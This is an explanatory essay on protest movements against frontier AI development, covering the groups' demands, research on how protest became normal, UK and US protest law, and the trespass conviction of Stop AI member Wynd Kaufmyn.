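# Protest and frontier AI development: legitimacy and effectiveness

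## Who protests against frontier AI, and what they want

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few well-funded companies build them, chiefly OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), but also Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Since 2023, people outside these companies have marched, petitioned, gone on hunger strike and blocked doors to slow or stop their development. Many of them want to halt training, the stage at which a model gains most of its abilities by processing enormous quantities of data on specialised chips.

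Campaigns against frontier AI tend to fall into a safety camp, which fears for humanity's survival, and an ethics camp, which objects to harms already under way. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* describes a march past AI offices in London in February 2026 that drew picture-book illustrators angry that AI companies scrape their work, people who objected to data centres' water use, and a computing graduate whose main fear was human extinction.

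The protesters share a complaint about who makes decisions about AI. Protesters outside OpenAI's office in October 2026 held signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech", as KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported. A woman who interrupted an AI conference in London asked whether anyone had held a referendum or cast a vote, according to a Turkish news report, *Londra'da yapay zeka etkinliği, Pull the Plug eylemiyle kesintiye uğradı*. The complaint is a fair description of the companies, which answer to owners and boards, but a less fair one of the law around them, because citizens of a democracy can vote for people who would regulate AI companies. Part of the grievance is therefore against governments that decline to regulate. Donald Trump announced in the autumn of 2026 that he wanted the companies to "self-police", according to a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva reposted.

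### Five groups

Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had published an open letter asking laboratories to halt their largest training runs for six months. PauseAI now has member groups in 17 countries. PauseAI (2024) proposes halting the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The halt would cover any system that has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, or can be expected by its developers to outperform GPT-4. All UN member states would sign a treaty, and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs. Companies surpassed GPT-4 long ago, so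 the proposal, read literally, would now forbid training a model only as good as those already on sale.

PauseAI wants the United States to act first because nearly all the leading companies are there, so its European members are appealing to a government they cannot vote for. According to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), an attendee's account of the group's conference, members ask politicians to back the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill, to speak openly about the danger of extinction, and to seek a US-China agreement to stop frontier development. The group uses lawful, non-violent methods, including marches, leafleting and meetings with representatives. Maxime Fournes, chief executive of PauseAI Global, calls tactics such as gluing oneself to roads "extremely counterproductive".

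Stop AI, a group founded in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, asks governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI smarter than humans. It calls itself a non-violent civil resistance organisation, and UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) likens its approach to that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, two British climate groups that turned to disruption. Members have blockaded OpenAI's doors, and police have arrested some of them for it. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, one of the group's founders, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices. *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (Thubron, 2025) reports that he asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop frontier development altogether.

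Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher from France, joined that hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London with a smaller request. He wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say that he would release no more frontier models if the other laboratories also stopped. Trazzi later founded Stop the AI Race, which has marched in San Francisco since March 2026. In July its single demand was still a conditional pause. Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026), citing the group's website, reports that it wanted the head of every major laboratory to commit publicly to pausing if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. By November the marchers wanted Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*.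 Clémence Peyrot, who runs the French group Pause IA, explained at the Paris march that nobody can trust the companies to guarantee the public's safety.

Pull the Plug comes from the ethics side. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, set it up in Britain at the end of 2025, and it launched in January 2026. Pull the Plug's *About Us* says its organisers are not "anti-AI". They want the UK government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI, in which ordinary people hear from experts and reach a decision, and to carry out whatever the assemblies decide. Earlier movements on climate and economics made the same demand but, as Transformer observes, rarely made much progress. The group has about 300 members and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry. It is non-violent but favours direct action. Members have interrupted a hotel dinner,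 where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak, with a banner and shouting. The group also organises marches, and Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* advertises one on 5 December 2026 to demand regulation.

The newest of the five, Irreplaceable, has the broadest backing. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded it in the United States, and it launched in August 2026 to seek federal legislation, KQED reported. On 20 October it organised walkouts in cities and on campuses across the country under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including National Nurses United, the Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen, the climate group Sunrise Movement, and Stop the AI Race. Most of these organisations existed for other purposes long before anyone protested against language models, and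 they bring their own demands as well as members. In Boston on the day of the walkout, the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association asked for "educators, not ed-tech", a demand about classrooms that has little to do with frontier AI development.

### Four demands

These protesters make different demands, although reporters often write that they all want to "stop AI". An outcome that satisfies one group can be a defeat for another.

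The mildest demand is regulation, meaning rules for building or using AI. A company that follows the rules could keep training larger models. Pull the Plug asks for regulation and a new body to write the rules. Irreplaceable wants regulation too, though its slogan goes further and calls for a freeze, which would last until Congress and the public had set limits.

A conditional pause halts the training of more capable systems, but campaigners attach different conditions to it. PauseAI's pause would end when somebody can show that the next systems are safe, while Stop the AI Race's would begin when everyone else agrees to one. The second is much easier for a chief executive to accept, because the promise requires no action until all the rivals have made it too. The writer Robin Sloan joined the July march for this reason, and in *Stop AI march* praises a protest movement with an objective that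 "could conceivably be met". The condition also makes the promise weak, because it may never be met. If it were met, people could keep using existing systems, and researchers would turn to narrower applications and safety work, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*.

A treaty can impose either a pause or a ban. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research centre whose president, Nate Soares, has marched with the protesters, drafted one that would impose a pause. Under MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research until development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe. Today's applications would stay available.

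Stop AI wants a permanent ban, while PauseAI would let development resume once it can be done safely. But PauseAI accepts that the problem of controlling very capable systems may have no solution, and says that in that case nobody should ever train them, as Stop AI already wants.

### Kinds of protest, and two kinds of legitimacy

Protest here means public action by which people object to what a company or government is doing and press it to change. They might sign a petition, or boycott a product by refusing to buy or use it. Direct action obstructs or interrupts what people oppose, and it may be lawful or unlawful. The banner at the Nvidia dinner was direct action whether or not unfurling it broke a law. Civil disobedience is a deliberate, principled breach of law that aims to change a law, policy or practice; philosophers dispute whether it must also be public and non-violent. People who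 illegally block a laboratory's gate to win a ban on AGI are engaging in both direct action and civil disobedience. A hunger strike on a public pavement is not necessarily either, however extreme it is for the striker.

People who call a protest "legitimate" may mean that it is justified, whatever anyone thinks of it (moral legitimacy), or that the public regards the protest and its methods as acceptable (perceived legitimacy). A survey can measure perceived legitimacy but can't settle whether a protest is justified. A justified blockade might be widely hated, and a popular march might be for a bad cause. An organiser who wants to win has reason to care about perceived legitimacy even when she is certain that she is in the right.

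### Why protest is an indirect lever

About two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office on the day of the October walkout. OpenAI could carry on as before, so it is unclear how a protest of this kind could change anything.

*Protest as a Political Resource* (Lipsky, 1968) explains how groups with nothing to bargain with can gain influence through protest. Michael Lipsky, a political scientist, was writing about American civil rights and anti-poverty campaigns, whose members had little power of their own. He doubts that fifteen people sitting uninvited in a mayor's office can move city hall by themselves, but they may be able to appeal to a wider public whose opinion the mayor cares about. Lipsky calls this the target's reference public. If the protest stirs these people, they enter the dispute as third parties and the mayor responds to them, so the protesters have created a bargaining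 resource. To do this, leaders must hold their own members together, attract the press, win over third parties and still ask for something the target is able to grant. These tasks can conflict, since a stunt that thrills the members may repel the third parties.

AI campaigners mostly expect protest to work through public pressure, and even some who blockade think this. Before a sit-in at OpenAI's gate in October 2024, Stop AI announced that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. One of its organisers then made a weaker claim in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), that the blockade would be a nuisance to the company and draw public attention, after which many other communities would have to act together. The organiser's version is more believable. David Green, who helped to organise the Boston walkout, described a longer process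 to Boston 25 News in *From classrooms to State House* (2026), in which politicians listen to worried voters and then pass laws that put pressure on the companies. *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) likewise bases its case for mass campaigning on public pressure and the political momentum it creates.

Trazzi's original plan was unusual because its third parties were the other laboratories. During his hunger strike, he told reporters that if enough chief executives said publicly that they would stop, global coordination around a pause would follow.

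There are five routes by which a protest could reach a laboratory:

- Public opinion. Protest may persuade people, or it may raise the salience of AI, meaning the weight they give it against other issues. Either matters only if somebody with power over the companies then responds.
- Legislators. They can bind every company in their territory at once, which no boycott can do, but they can also hold a hearing and pass nothing.
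- Company costs. A company compares its disruption cost, which is what it loses if the protest continues, with its concession cost, which is what it loses by giving in. For a frontier laboratory the cost of stopping alone is enormous, since its rivals would carry on. PauseAI admits as much when it says that companies cannot be expected to give up their advantage for long unless the others do too.
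- Employees. Few people can do this work, and they can object from inside or leave. Protesters in San Francisco in May 2024 carried signs urging OpenAI's staff to quit.
- The sites where companies build computing capacity. Fournes calls this infrastructure a "very physical, concrete object of protest". At the Denver walkout people rallied outside the state's utilities regulator and asked for a statewide moratorium, Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reported.

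### Four kinds of result

Campaigners and journalists tend to say that a protest "worked" without saying what it achieved. Attention is the easiest result to get. The woman who interrupted the London conference got 153,000 likes on Instagram, and the Washington Post picked up the story. But some of those likes may have come from people who already agreed with her. Finding out whether a protest changed opinions takes surveys or experiments that compare people who encountered it with similar people who did not.

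A formal concession is a promise, a policy or a law. In January 2026 a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause, and he answered "I think so". Stop the AI Race told its supporters that he had said he would stop if everyone else did, which is a generous reading of his answer. Even on that reading, his commitment depended on all his competitors, and DeepMind did not have to change its training plans. Companies can also withdraw written commitments. Anthropic once committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that commitment before the first San Francisco march, as Trazzi (2026) points out in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*.

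Most of these groups ultimately want companies to cancel, delay or shrink training runs. This is the hardest result to establish, because outsiders seldom see a company's training plans, and a company that halts a run may do so for reasons other than protest.

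## How protest becomes ordinary political participation

The French psychologist Gustave Le Bon, writing about crowds in 1895, thought that people who protested in the street had given in to primitive instincts. A century later, 75% of Belgians approved of lawful demonstrations, according to *Who is that (wo)man in the street?* (Van Aelst and Walgrave, 2001). This change, which political scientists call normalisation, matters to campaigners against frontier AI because an ordinary march can attract people who would never block a laboratory's door, but a company may find such a march easier to ignore.

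### Seven acts and a scale

Conventional participation is political action through accepted channels, such as voting, party work and contacting representatives. Unconventional participation takes place outside those channels and includes demonstrations, boycotts and occupations. Samuel Barnes and Max Kaase based *Political Action* (1979) on this distinction, after a decade of unrest in rich countries. They surveyed people in eight of those countries between 1973 and 1976 (archive entry for Barnes and Kaase's *Political Action* dataset, 2006).

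The interviewers asked about seven acts: signing a petition, joining a boycott, attending a lawful demonstration, refusing to pay rent or taxes, joining a wildcat strike (one that no union has authorised), occupying a building and blocking traffic. The World Database of Happiness lists these acts in *Study Barnes et al. (1979)*, its entry on the West German survey. People said how strongly they approved or disapproved of each act, and whether they had done it, would do it, might do it or would never do it. Barnes and Kaase combined the answers into a scale of "protest potential".

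A scale of this kind assumes that the acts have an order. Jasny, who has tested the normalisation thesis on surveys from several decades, traces the method to the sociologist Louis Guttman. On a perfect Guttman scale, someone who would do one act would also do every milder one. Someone who would occupy a building would presumably also sign a petition, but many people who sign petitions would never occupy a building. A person's score shows the strongest act they would do. For many people, this is a lawful demonstration. Cohen, in *Political protest and power distance*, found that the lawful demonstration marks the turning point between undemanding and demanding acts in the World Values Survey, a long-running series of international opinion polls.

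YouGov's *Protests* (2026) asked 1,140 American citizens about a similar list in the spring of 2026. The acts closest to the original seven came out like this:

| Act | Always or usually acceptable | Have done it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a petition | 88% | 37% |
| Attending a march or rally | 82% | 18% |
| Boycotting products | 81% | 27% |
| Going on strike | 73% | 6% |
| Taking part in a sit-in | 67% | 3% |
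| Refusing to pay taxes | 16% | 1% |
| Blocking traffic | 12% | 2% |

Approval drops by 51 points between the sit-in and the refusal to pay taxes. The wording may exaggerate the drop a little, since "going on strike" sounds milder than a wildcat strike and a sit-in milder than an occupation. Still, most of PauseAI's tactics are on the popular side of the drop. Some of the other groups' tactics are unpopular. Only 29% of Americans accept interrupting a politician's speech, and 18% accept people locking themselves to structures.

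Van Aelst and Walgrave thought Barnes and Kaase's most important finding was that conventional and unconventional participation go together. People who demonstrated had not usually given up on parties and elections.

### The thesis that protest became normal

In 1998, David Meyer and Sidney Tarrow described Western democracies as "social movement societies". Van Laer (2008) summarises the idea as protest becoming both more frequent and more normal. Meyer and Tarrow also thought that protest had spread from the young to the old, from men to women, and from workers and students to everyone else.

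There is good survey evidence that protest has become more common. In *Who Demonstrates?*, a draft of an article published in 2005, Norris, Walgrave and Van Aelst (2003) compared the 1970s interviews with later surveys in about two dozen countries. In Belgium, the share of people who had ever attended a lawful demonstration rose from 13% in the early 1980s to 39% around 2000. In the Netherlands, it rose from 7% in the mid-1970s to 32%. The increase was smaller in the United States and Britain, where most of the marches against frontier AI have taken place. Over the same quarter-century, the share rose from 12% to 20% in the United States and from 6% to 13% in Britain, where it was a point lower than in the early 1990s.

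These figures count anyone who has ever protested, so the share can rise simply because older people who never marched die and younger people who marched once replace them. American growth also seems to have slowed since. In 2026, 23% of YouGov's respondents had ever attended a protest, not much above the 20% of a quarter-century earlier, though the two questions differ.

The thesis also holds that the protesters themselves became normal. Norris and colleagues set out three views of who demonstrates: disaffected people who have lost faith in the political system, conventional activists who use marches as one more tool, or different people depending on the cause. They tested the first two using a 1999 survey of the Flemish electorate. Demonstrators were younger than average and leaned to the centre-left, but they trusted the government about as much as other people did and were more likely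 to belong to parties, unions and civic groups.

For the third view, the researchers went to seven demonstrations in Belgium between 1998 and 2001. Supervisors counted the rows of marchers, and interviewers handed questionnaires to people at fixed intervals. They obtained 2,448 responses, including some short interviews used to check the postal replies. The crowds differed a good deal by cause. Marches against racism and globalisation drew younger, better-educated people, while the unions' marches drew a more working-class crowd. None of the seven crowds was full of people who rejected the state. But the method suits peaceful marches. Some militants at the anti-globalisation march refused the questionnaire, and the researchers admit that they could not have sampled a violent protest properly, so we can learn little from their results about people who blockade buildings.

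Van Aelst and Walgrave had already studied four of these marches, and their conclusion was more qualified than their subtitle, "From the normalisation of protest to the normalisation of the protester", suggests. About 52% of the marchers had been through higher education, compared with 28% of Belgians, and about 64% had recently been active in an association, compared with 37% of the population. Few marchers were unemployed or had left school early, even at a march for higher social security benefits.

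The White March was the exception. In October 1996, 300,000 people, about 3% of the population, marched through Brussels after the police and courts had bungled the case of Marc Dutroux, who kidnapped and murdered children. Nobody recorded the marchers' backgrounds that day, but surveys at later, smaller local White Marches found that the crowds closely resembled the national population. Newspapers had recruited the marchers, so the call reached the general public and not just members of organisations. Almost 60% of the people interviewed at the local marches had never demonstrated before, compared with 5% to 16% at protests with less publicity.

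### How normal are AI protests?

This research suggests checking four things in any movement: who takes part, which established organisations join, how police and officials treat the protests, and whether participants also lobby and vote.

Most of the turnout figures here are rough. Those for San Francisco come from Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), Hunter's *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (2026), KQED, and an AFP news agency report carried by the Greek site Enikos. The source for London's latest march is an Anadolu agency report in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak.

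| Date | Place | Turnout | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI's first actions | No figure | – |
| Summer 2025 | London | A few dozen | Transformer, no method given |
| 28 February 2026 | London | About 300 at the peak; 500 over the day | Transformer's estimate, no estimator named; Pull the Plug claimed the 500 |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred | Transformer |
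| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Hundreds | Hunter, a reporter, no method given |
| 20 October 2026 | OpenAI's office, San Francisco | About two dozen, within a walkout across 50 US cities and campuses | KQED |
| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco | About 150 | AFP, in Enikos |
| Late November 2026 | London | Hundreds | Anadolu, in Yeni Şafak |

London's protests grew between 2025 and 2026, but it is unclear whether they grew steadily during 2026, because the "hundreds" reported in November could be more or fewer people than in February. In San Francisco, the July march was probably the largest. The November march was smaller, even though it came just before Trump was due to meet Xi.

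The protests spread to more cities. Stop the AI Race announced November rallies in about 20 cities, and the October walkout reached 50. If every site had drawn as few people as OpenAI's office in San Francisco, about 1,200 people would have taken part in the walkout nationwide, but San Francisco may not have been typical.

All these crowds are small by the standards of ordinary protest. Van Aelst and Walgrave found that Belgian protest marches in the 1990s had an average of 1,039 participants. The true average was lower, because the newspapers and police archives they used miss many small events. Even so, the ability to bring 300 people to King's Cross seems a poor reason to call a movement normal.

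The London crowd in February was varied. Transformer's reporter expected everyone to be talking about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had filled technology news all week, but the marchers who were asked about it hadn't been following it. The San Francisco crowd in March was closer to the stereotype, "mostly men, very earnest, and nearly all white". One placard made a joke that only people who follow the industry closely would get, playing on the phrase "consistently candid" from the statement in which OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

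American protesters tend to be more educated than the general public. YouGov found that 36% of graduates had attended a protest, compared with 17% of people without a degree. An educated crowd outside Anthropic is therefore not unusual, but a mostly male crowd is, because American men and women are about equally likely to have protested.

Walgrave and Verhulst (2009) distinguish two ways in which protest can become more diverse. Different kinds of people may hold separate protests, or they may attend the same one. AI protests have clearly become more diverse in the first way, with software engineers marching in July and teachers in October. The February protest in London is the best example of the second. But these judgments about AI protests rest on reporters' impressions, and a survey like the Belgian ones would be better evidence than any of them.

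AI protest looks most normal where established organisations have joined it. Global Action Plan, an environmental group that coordinated protests against British data centres the same weekend, supported the London march. National unions and civil rights leaders backed the October walkout, but it is less clear what they contributed. When Belgian unions organised a march, about nine in ten of the marchers were union members. Unions that mobilised their members to that extent would have drawn more than the two dozen people who turned out in San Francisco. There, at least, the walkout's partners seem to have provided endorsements more than participants.

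The evidence on policing is thin. Van Aelst and Walgrave cite research that police in Western countries had come to prefer negotiating with demonstrators to repressing them. The February march in London briefly held up traffic on a main road, and Transformer's account describes no confrontation. Police have, however, arrested members of Stop AI for blockading OpenAI's doors. The contrast fits a remark by the sociologist Donatella della Porta, whom Van Aelst and Walgrave quote, that some forms of protest become normal while others become more stigmatised.

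Some officials consider the campaigners worth talking to. Senator Bernie Sanders visited MIRI's offices in February 2026 to meet Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, and Soares spoke at the San Francisco protest the following month. But Sanders has spent his career opposing billionaires, so his interest is weak evidence of how the average senator views a march against AI.

Many AI protesters lobby as well as march, since PauseAI trains its members to meet their representatives. Whether they vote is unknown, but research on other protesters makes it likely that they vote about as often as anyone else. *Anti-politics in Action?*, an article on how to measure protest, reports that failing to vote does not predict taking part in demonstrations.

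### What protesters lose by becoming ordinary

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward thought that movements lost by becoming ordinary. *Poor People's Movements* (1977) examines the American movements of unemployed and industrial workers in the 1930s, and the civil rights and welfare rights movements after the Second World War. Piven and Cloward argued that poor people won concessions when they disrupted institutions, for example by striking, rioting or refusing to pay rent. Organisers then tried to make the gains last by enrolling members, raising money and negotiating with officials. This drew people off the streets, so officials had little reason to give them anything.

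The two returned to the subject in 1991, arguing that once protest follows a routine, people need resources to run an organisation and compete with other groups in regular politics, and that the poor have the fewest. The Belgian surveys support them on who attends protests.

Van Aelst and Walgrave set out this argument about class, but they add in a note that only Piven and Cloward deny that protest is a normal form of politics, and that Piven and Cloward's case is normative rather than empirical. That is unfair, because Piven and Cloward had written a book of historical case studies. It also misses the point, because a survey can show how representative marchers are but not whether the government gave way to them. The case studies have their own weakness, since disruption may have faded for reasons unrelated to the organisers, such as an improving economy, and left the organisations as the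 only part of the movement to survive.

Even if Piven and Cloward are right about the poor, it does not follow that AI campaigners should avoid routine. The people in their cases could withhold something that others depended on, such as factory labor or rent. Most people who march past OpenAI do not work there, and the company would lose little if they all cancelled their subscriptions, so they have little disruptive power to lose by becoming respectable. Nurses and teachers do have some, but a walkout would disrupt hospitals and schools rather than AI training.

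Campaigners against AI could lose the benefit of novelty. Van Aelst and Walgrave quote the political scientist Russell Dalton, who observed that as protest becomes less unconventional "it also becomes less noticeable and newsworthy". AFP sent a correspondent to watch 150 people protest in San Francisco, and a Greek website ran the story. Organisers of a pensions march that size could not expect the same attention. If protests against AI become monthly, they will probably need far bigger crowds to get as much coverage.

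The reply to Piven and Cloward is that routine protest recruits more people and gains more political access. Many people who agree with a cause don't march for it. Van Aelst and Walgrave report that 74% of the Dutch population were potential participants in the peace marches of the 1980s, but only 4% took part. Making a march easier and safer to join should narrow that gap. People also rarely march alone (only 7% of the marchers interviewed in Brussels did), and it's easier to persuade a friend to walk through London than to risk arrest at a locked door. Turnout in London grew from a few dozen to about 300 after PauseAI joined forces with Pull the Plug, which is consistent with this reply. But this is only one comparison, and people may have become more worried about AI in the meantime.

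Alex McCoy, who works on coalitions with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised constituencies that take part will shape the law. If so, safety campaigners who stay out of ordinary politics would see their concerns left out. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears instead that a popular movement would take up data centres and child safety and drop the risk of extinction.

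Belgium's White March gives some support to Leicht's worry. It drew one of the broadest crowds on record partly because it made no specific demands. The marchers carried no slogans, and their message was roughly that things could not go on like this. A march open to everyone who dislikes AI might draw a similar crowd, but it would give AI labs no specific demand to accept or refuse.

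## Where the law draws the line

In both Britain and the United States, whether a protest is legal depends much less on its cause than on where the protesters stand and whom they obstruct. The marches in London and San Francisco went along public streets, where the law in both countries protects protest. Stop AI held its best-known blockade on OpenAI's property, a few feet from a public pavement, and one of its members went to jail.

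### The United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, peaceful assembly and petitions to the government. It restricts only the government, so OpenAI can ask protesters to leave its land without violating it, but a city might well violate it by clearing the same people off the sidewalk.

How far officials may restrict a protest depends on where it takes place. Streets, pavements and parks are public forums, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Hague v. CIO* (1939) as places people have long used for assembly and debate. Officials can rarely ban a protest there because of its message. Under *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), they can regulate its time, place and manner if the rule doesn't depend on what the speakers say, is narrowly tailored to a significant public interest, and leaves ample other ways to communicate. A city can therefore require a permit for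 a march that will fill a road, but it can't refuse the permit because the marchers oppose AI.

Protesters have fewer rights at a company's doorway because it is private property. In *Lloyd Corp. v. Tanner* (1972), the Supreme Court found no First Amendment right to hand out anti-war leaflets in a private shopping centre. California's own constitution does protect speech in shopping centres that work like a town square. But in *Ralphs Grocery* (2012), the state's supreme court held that the area outside a supermarket's door did not qualify, because nothing about it encouraged people to stop and talk. Protesters at an office entrance have an even weaker claim.

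Protesting on the pavement does not give anyone a right to block a building's entrance. The Supreme Court remarked in *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965) that demonstrators could not cordon off the entrance to a public or private building and let through only those who agreed to listen.

### England and Wales

Articles 10 and 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights protect expression and peaceful assembly, and the Human Rights Act 1998 obliges police and courts to respect them. The state may limit both rights by law, for instance to protect public safety or other people's rights, if the limit is proportionate to its purpose. The Public Order Act 1986 normally requires march organisers to give the police six days' written notice. They don't need permission, but a senior officer can impose conditions, such as a different route.

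The most important judgment for blockades is *DPP v Ziegler* (2021). Four people lay down in a road leading to an arms fair in east London, with their arms locked inside boxes, and the police took about 90 minutes to remove them. Prosecutors charged them with obstructing the highway, which is an offence only if the person has no lawful excuse. The UK Supreme Court restored their acquittals, holding that protesters can have a lawful excuse even for deliberate obstruction if convicting them would interfere disproportionately with their rights. Judges consider how long the obstruction lasted, how much of the road it took up, whether it was peaceful, and whether it was aimed at the thing the protesters objected to. People who briefly blocked the lorry entrance to a data centre could make a similar case, and a stronger one than people who stopped commuters to publicise the dangers of AI.

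Later judgments narrowed *Ziegler*. In *DPP v Cuciurean* (2022), the High Court ruled that courts need not weigh proportionality afresh in cases of aggravated trespass, the offence of trespassing in order to obstruct or disrupt a lawful activity. The defendant had occupied a tunnel on land meant for a railway. The Court of Appeal took a similar view of significant damage to property that year, in a case that arose after protesters in Bristol toppled a statue of the slave trader Edward Colston. *Ziegler* therefore offers some help to protesters who block a road, but very little to those who occupy a laboratory's lobby.

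Parliament has also made the law stricter, largely in response to climate protests. The Public Order Act 2023 created an offence of "locking on", with a maximum sentence of six months. It covers people who attach themselves to something or attach one object to another, so a chain on an office door could qualify if it caused, or was capable of causing, serious disruption. The accused can plead a reasonable excuse.

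The same Act punishes interference with key national infrastructure with up to 12 months in prison. As passed in 2023, its list of infrastructure included roads, railways and power generation but not data centres. The government has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since 2024, but that separate label creates no offence. However, ministers can extend the Act's list by regulations, as they proposed in late 2025 for life-sciences sites, so they could add data centres without a new Act.

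In 2023, ministers used regulations to lower the threshold for police conditions on marches, so that any disruption "more than minor" would count as serious. The High Court quashed the regulations in 2024, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in 2025. By then ministers were promoting a Crime and Policing Bill that would ban people from hiding their identity at protests in areas the police designate. They later proposed that police should also take account of cumulative disruption from repeated protests, which would affect a group that marches past the same offices every few months. Organisers have to check which provisions are in force on the day they march.

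### The prosecution of Wynd Kaufmyn

Wynd Kaufmyn taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years before she joined Stop AI. On Saturday, 22 February 2025, she and other members went to OpenAI's headquarters in the city. The offices were closed, KQED reported. Reichstadter told onlookers that they had a "right of necessity" to act against an imminent threat to their lives, then locked a steel chain through the handles of the front door.

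The protesters sat down in front of the door, and OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, officers told them that they were on private property and could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. When they refused, the police cited them and cut the chain. Because the protesters could have said whatever they liked within sight of the same door, it was hard to argue that the police were suppressing their message.

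Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, another founder of Stop AI, all faced charges. They readily admitted that they had obstructed OpenAI's business, and said they were going to court to draw attention to their cause. A member of their defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre, but a court quashed it in December 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Kaufmyn was the first of the group to stand trial in the city. In June 2026 a jury found her guilty of four misdemeanours under California's Penal Code:

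- interfering with a business (section 602.1(a))
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business (section 602(k))
- unlawful assembly (section 407)
- refusing to disperse (section 409)

The last of these, section 409, covers refusing to disperse from an unlawful assembly as well as from a riot, though the District Attorney describes it as refusal to disperse "at a riot". Under section 407, two people who gather to do something unlawful are enough to make an unlawful assembly, so a sit-in can qualify.

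Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the first count "because of first amendment issues", according to Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, quoted in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She did not explain his reasoning further. Section 602.1 exempts constitutionally protected activity, which may be why he dismissed that count. According to Mishaan, the other three convictions stand, including the one for trespass, so the dismissal did not establish a right to chain a company's door.

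Kaufmyn had faced up to a year in jail and expected about 30 days. The judge sentenced her to 14 days, but she had to serve only seven because each day in custody counted as two. She also owed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She began her sentence on 14 August. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* reports that she is believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. That can only be true if it means jailed as a sentence, because Reichstadter had been in the same county's jail the previous December, after he allegedly broke a court order to stay away from OpenAI.

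Kaufmyn's sentence included an order of the same kind, which requires her to stay at least 20 yards (60 feet) from OpenAI's headquarters. The pavement that the police offered her was a few feet from the door, so the order rules out the lawful protest she could have held in 2025. Mishaan said she would challenge it. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld a 36-foot zone around the entrances of a Florida abortion clinic, where protesters had repeatedly blocked access, and struck down some much wider restrictions. But *Madsen* concerned a civil injunction, and judges have more freedom to restrict someone a jury has convicted. For a small group that protests at one company's door, an order like this may well be a bigger obstacle than a week in jail.

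### The necessity defence

Kaufmyn pleaded not guilty and argued that she had acted out of necessity. This defence excuses a crime that somebody committed to prevent a greater harm, such as breaking into a cabin to escape a blizzard. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), the standard instruction that judges read to juries, requires the defendant to prove six things:

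1. She acted in an emergency to prevent a significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one avoided.
4. She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would also have believed this in the circumstances.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

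The defence fails unless she shows that each of the six is more likely than not to be true. For a risk like extinction, she would have to prove only that there was an emergency and that a reasonable person would have thought the blockade necessary, not that AI will probably kill everyone.

It is unclear whether the jurors considered these six points. A judge gives the instruction only if there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept the defence. NDTV, citing the Guardian, reported that David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports Kaufmyn, said the jury had rejected the defence. If Begert gave the instruction, the guilty verdict means that the jurors found at least one element unproven, though we don't know which. If he didn't, they were never asked to consider the defence. He let Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, testify about the dangers of AI, which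 suggests that he took the defence seriously but doesn't show whether he gave the instruction.

The sixth element is the easiest for Kaufmyn to meet, because she had taught computing but had not built frontier models. Her sincerity is also hard to doubt. She said before the trial that she and the others believed there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", and she was willing to go to jail. But the fourth element requires a more specific belief, that the act was necessary to prevent the harm. A prosecutor could point out that Reichstadter praised the blockades for getting "attention around the world", which someone could value without believing that a blockade would prevent anything.

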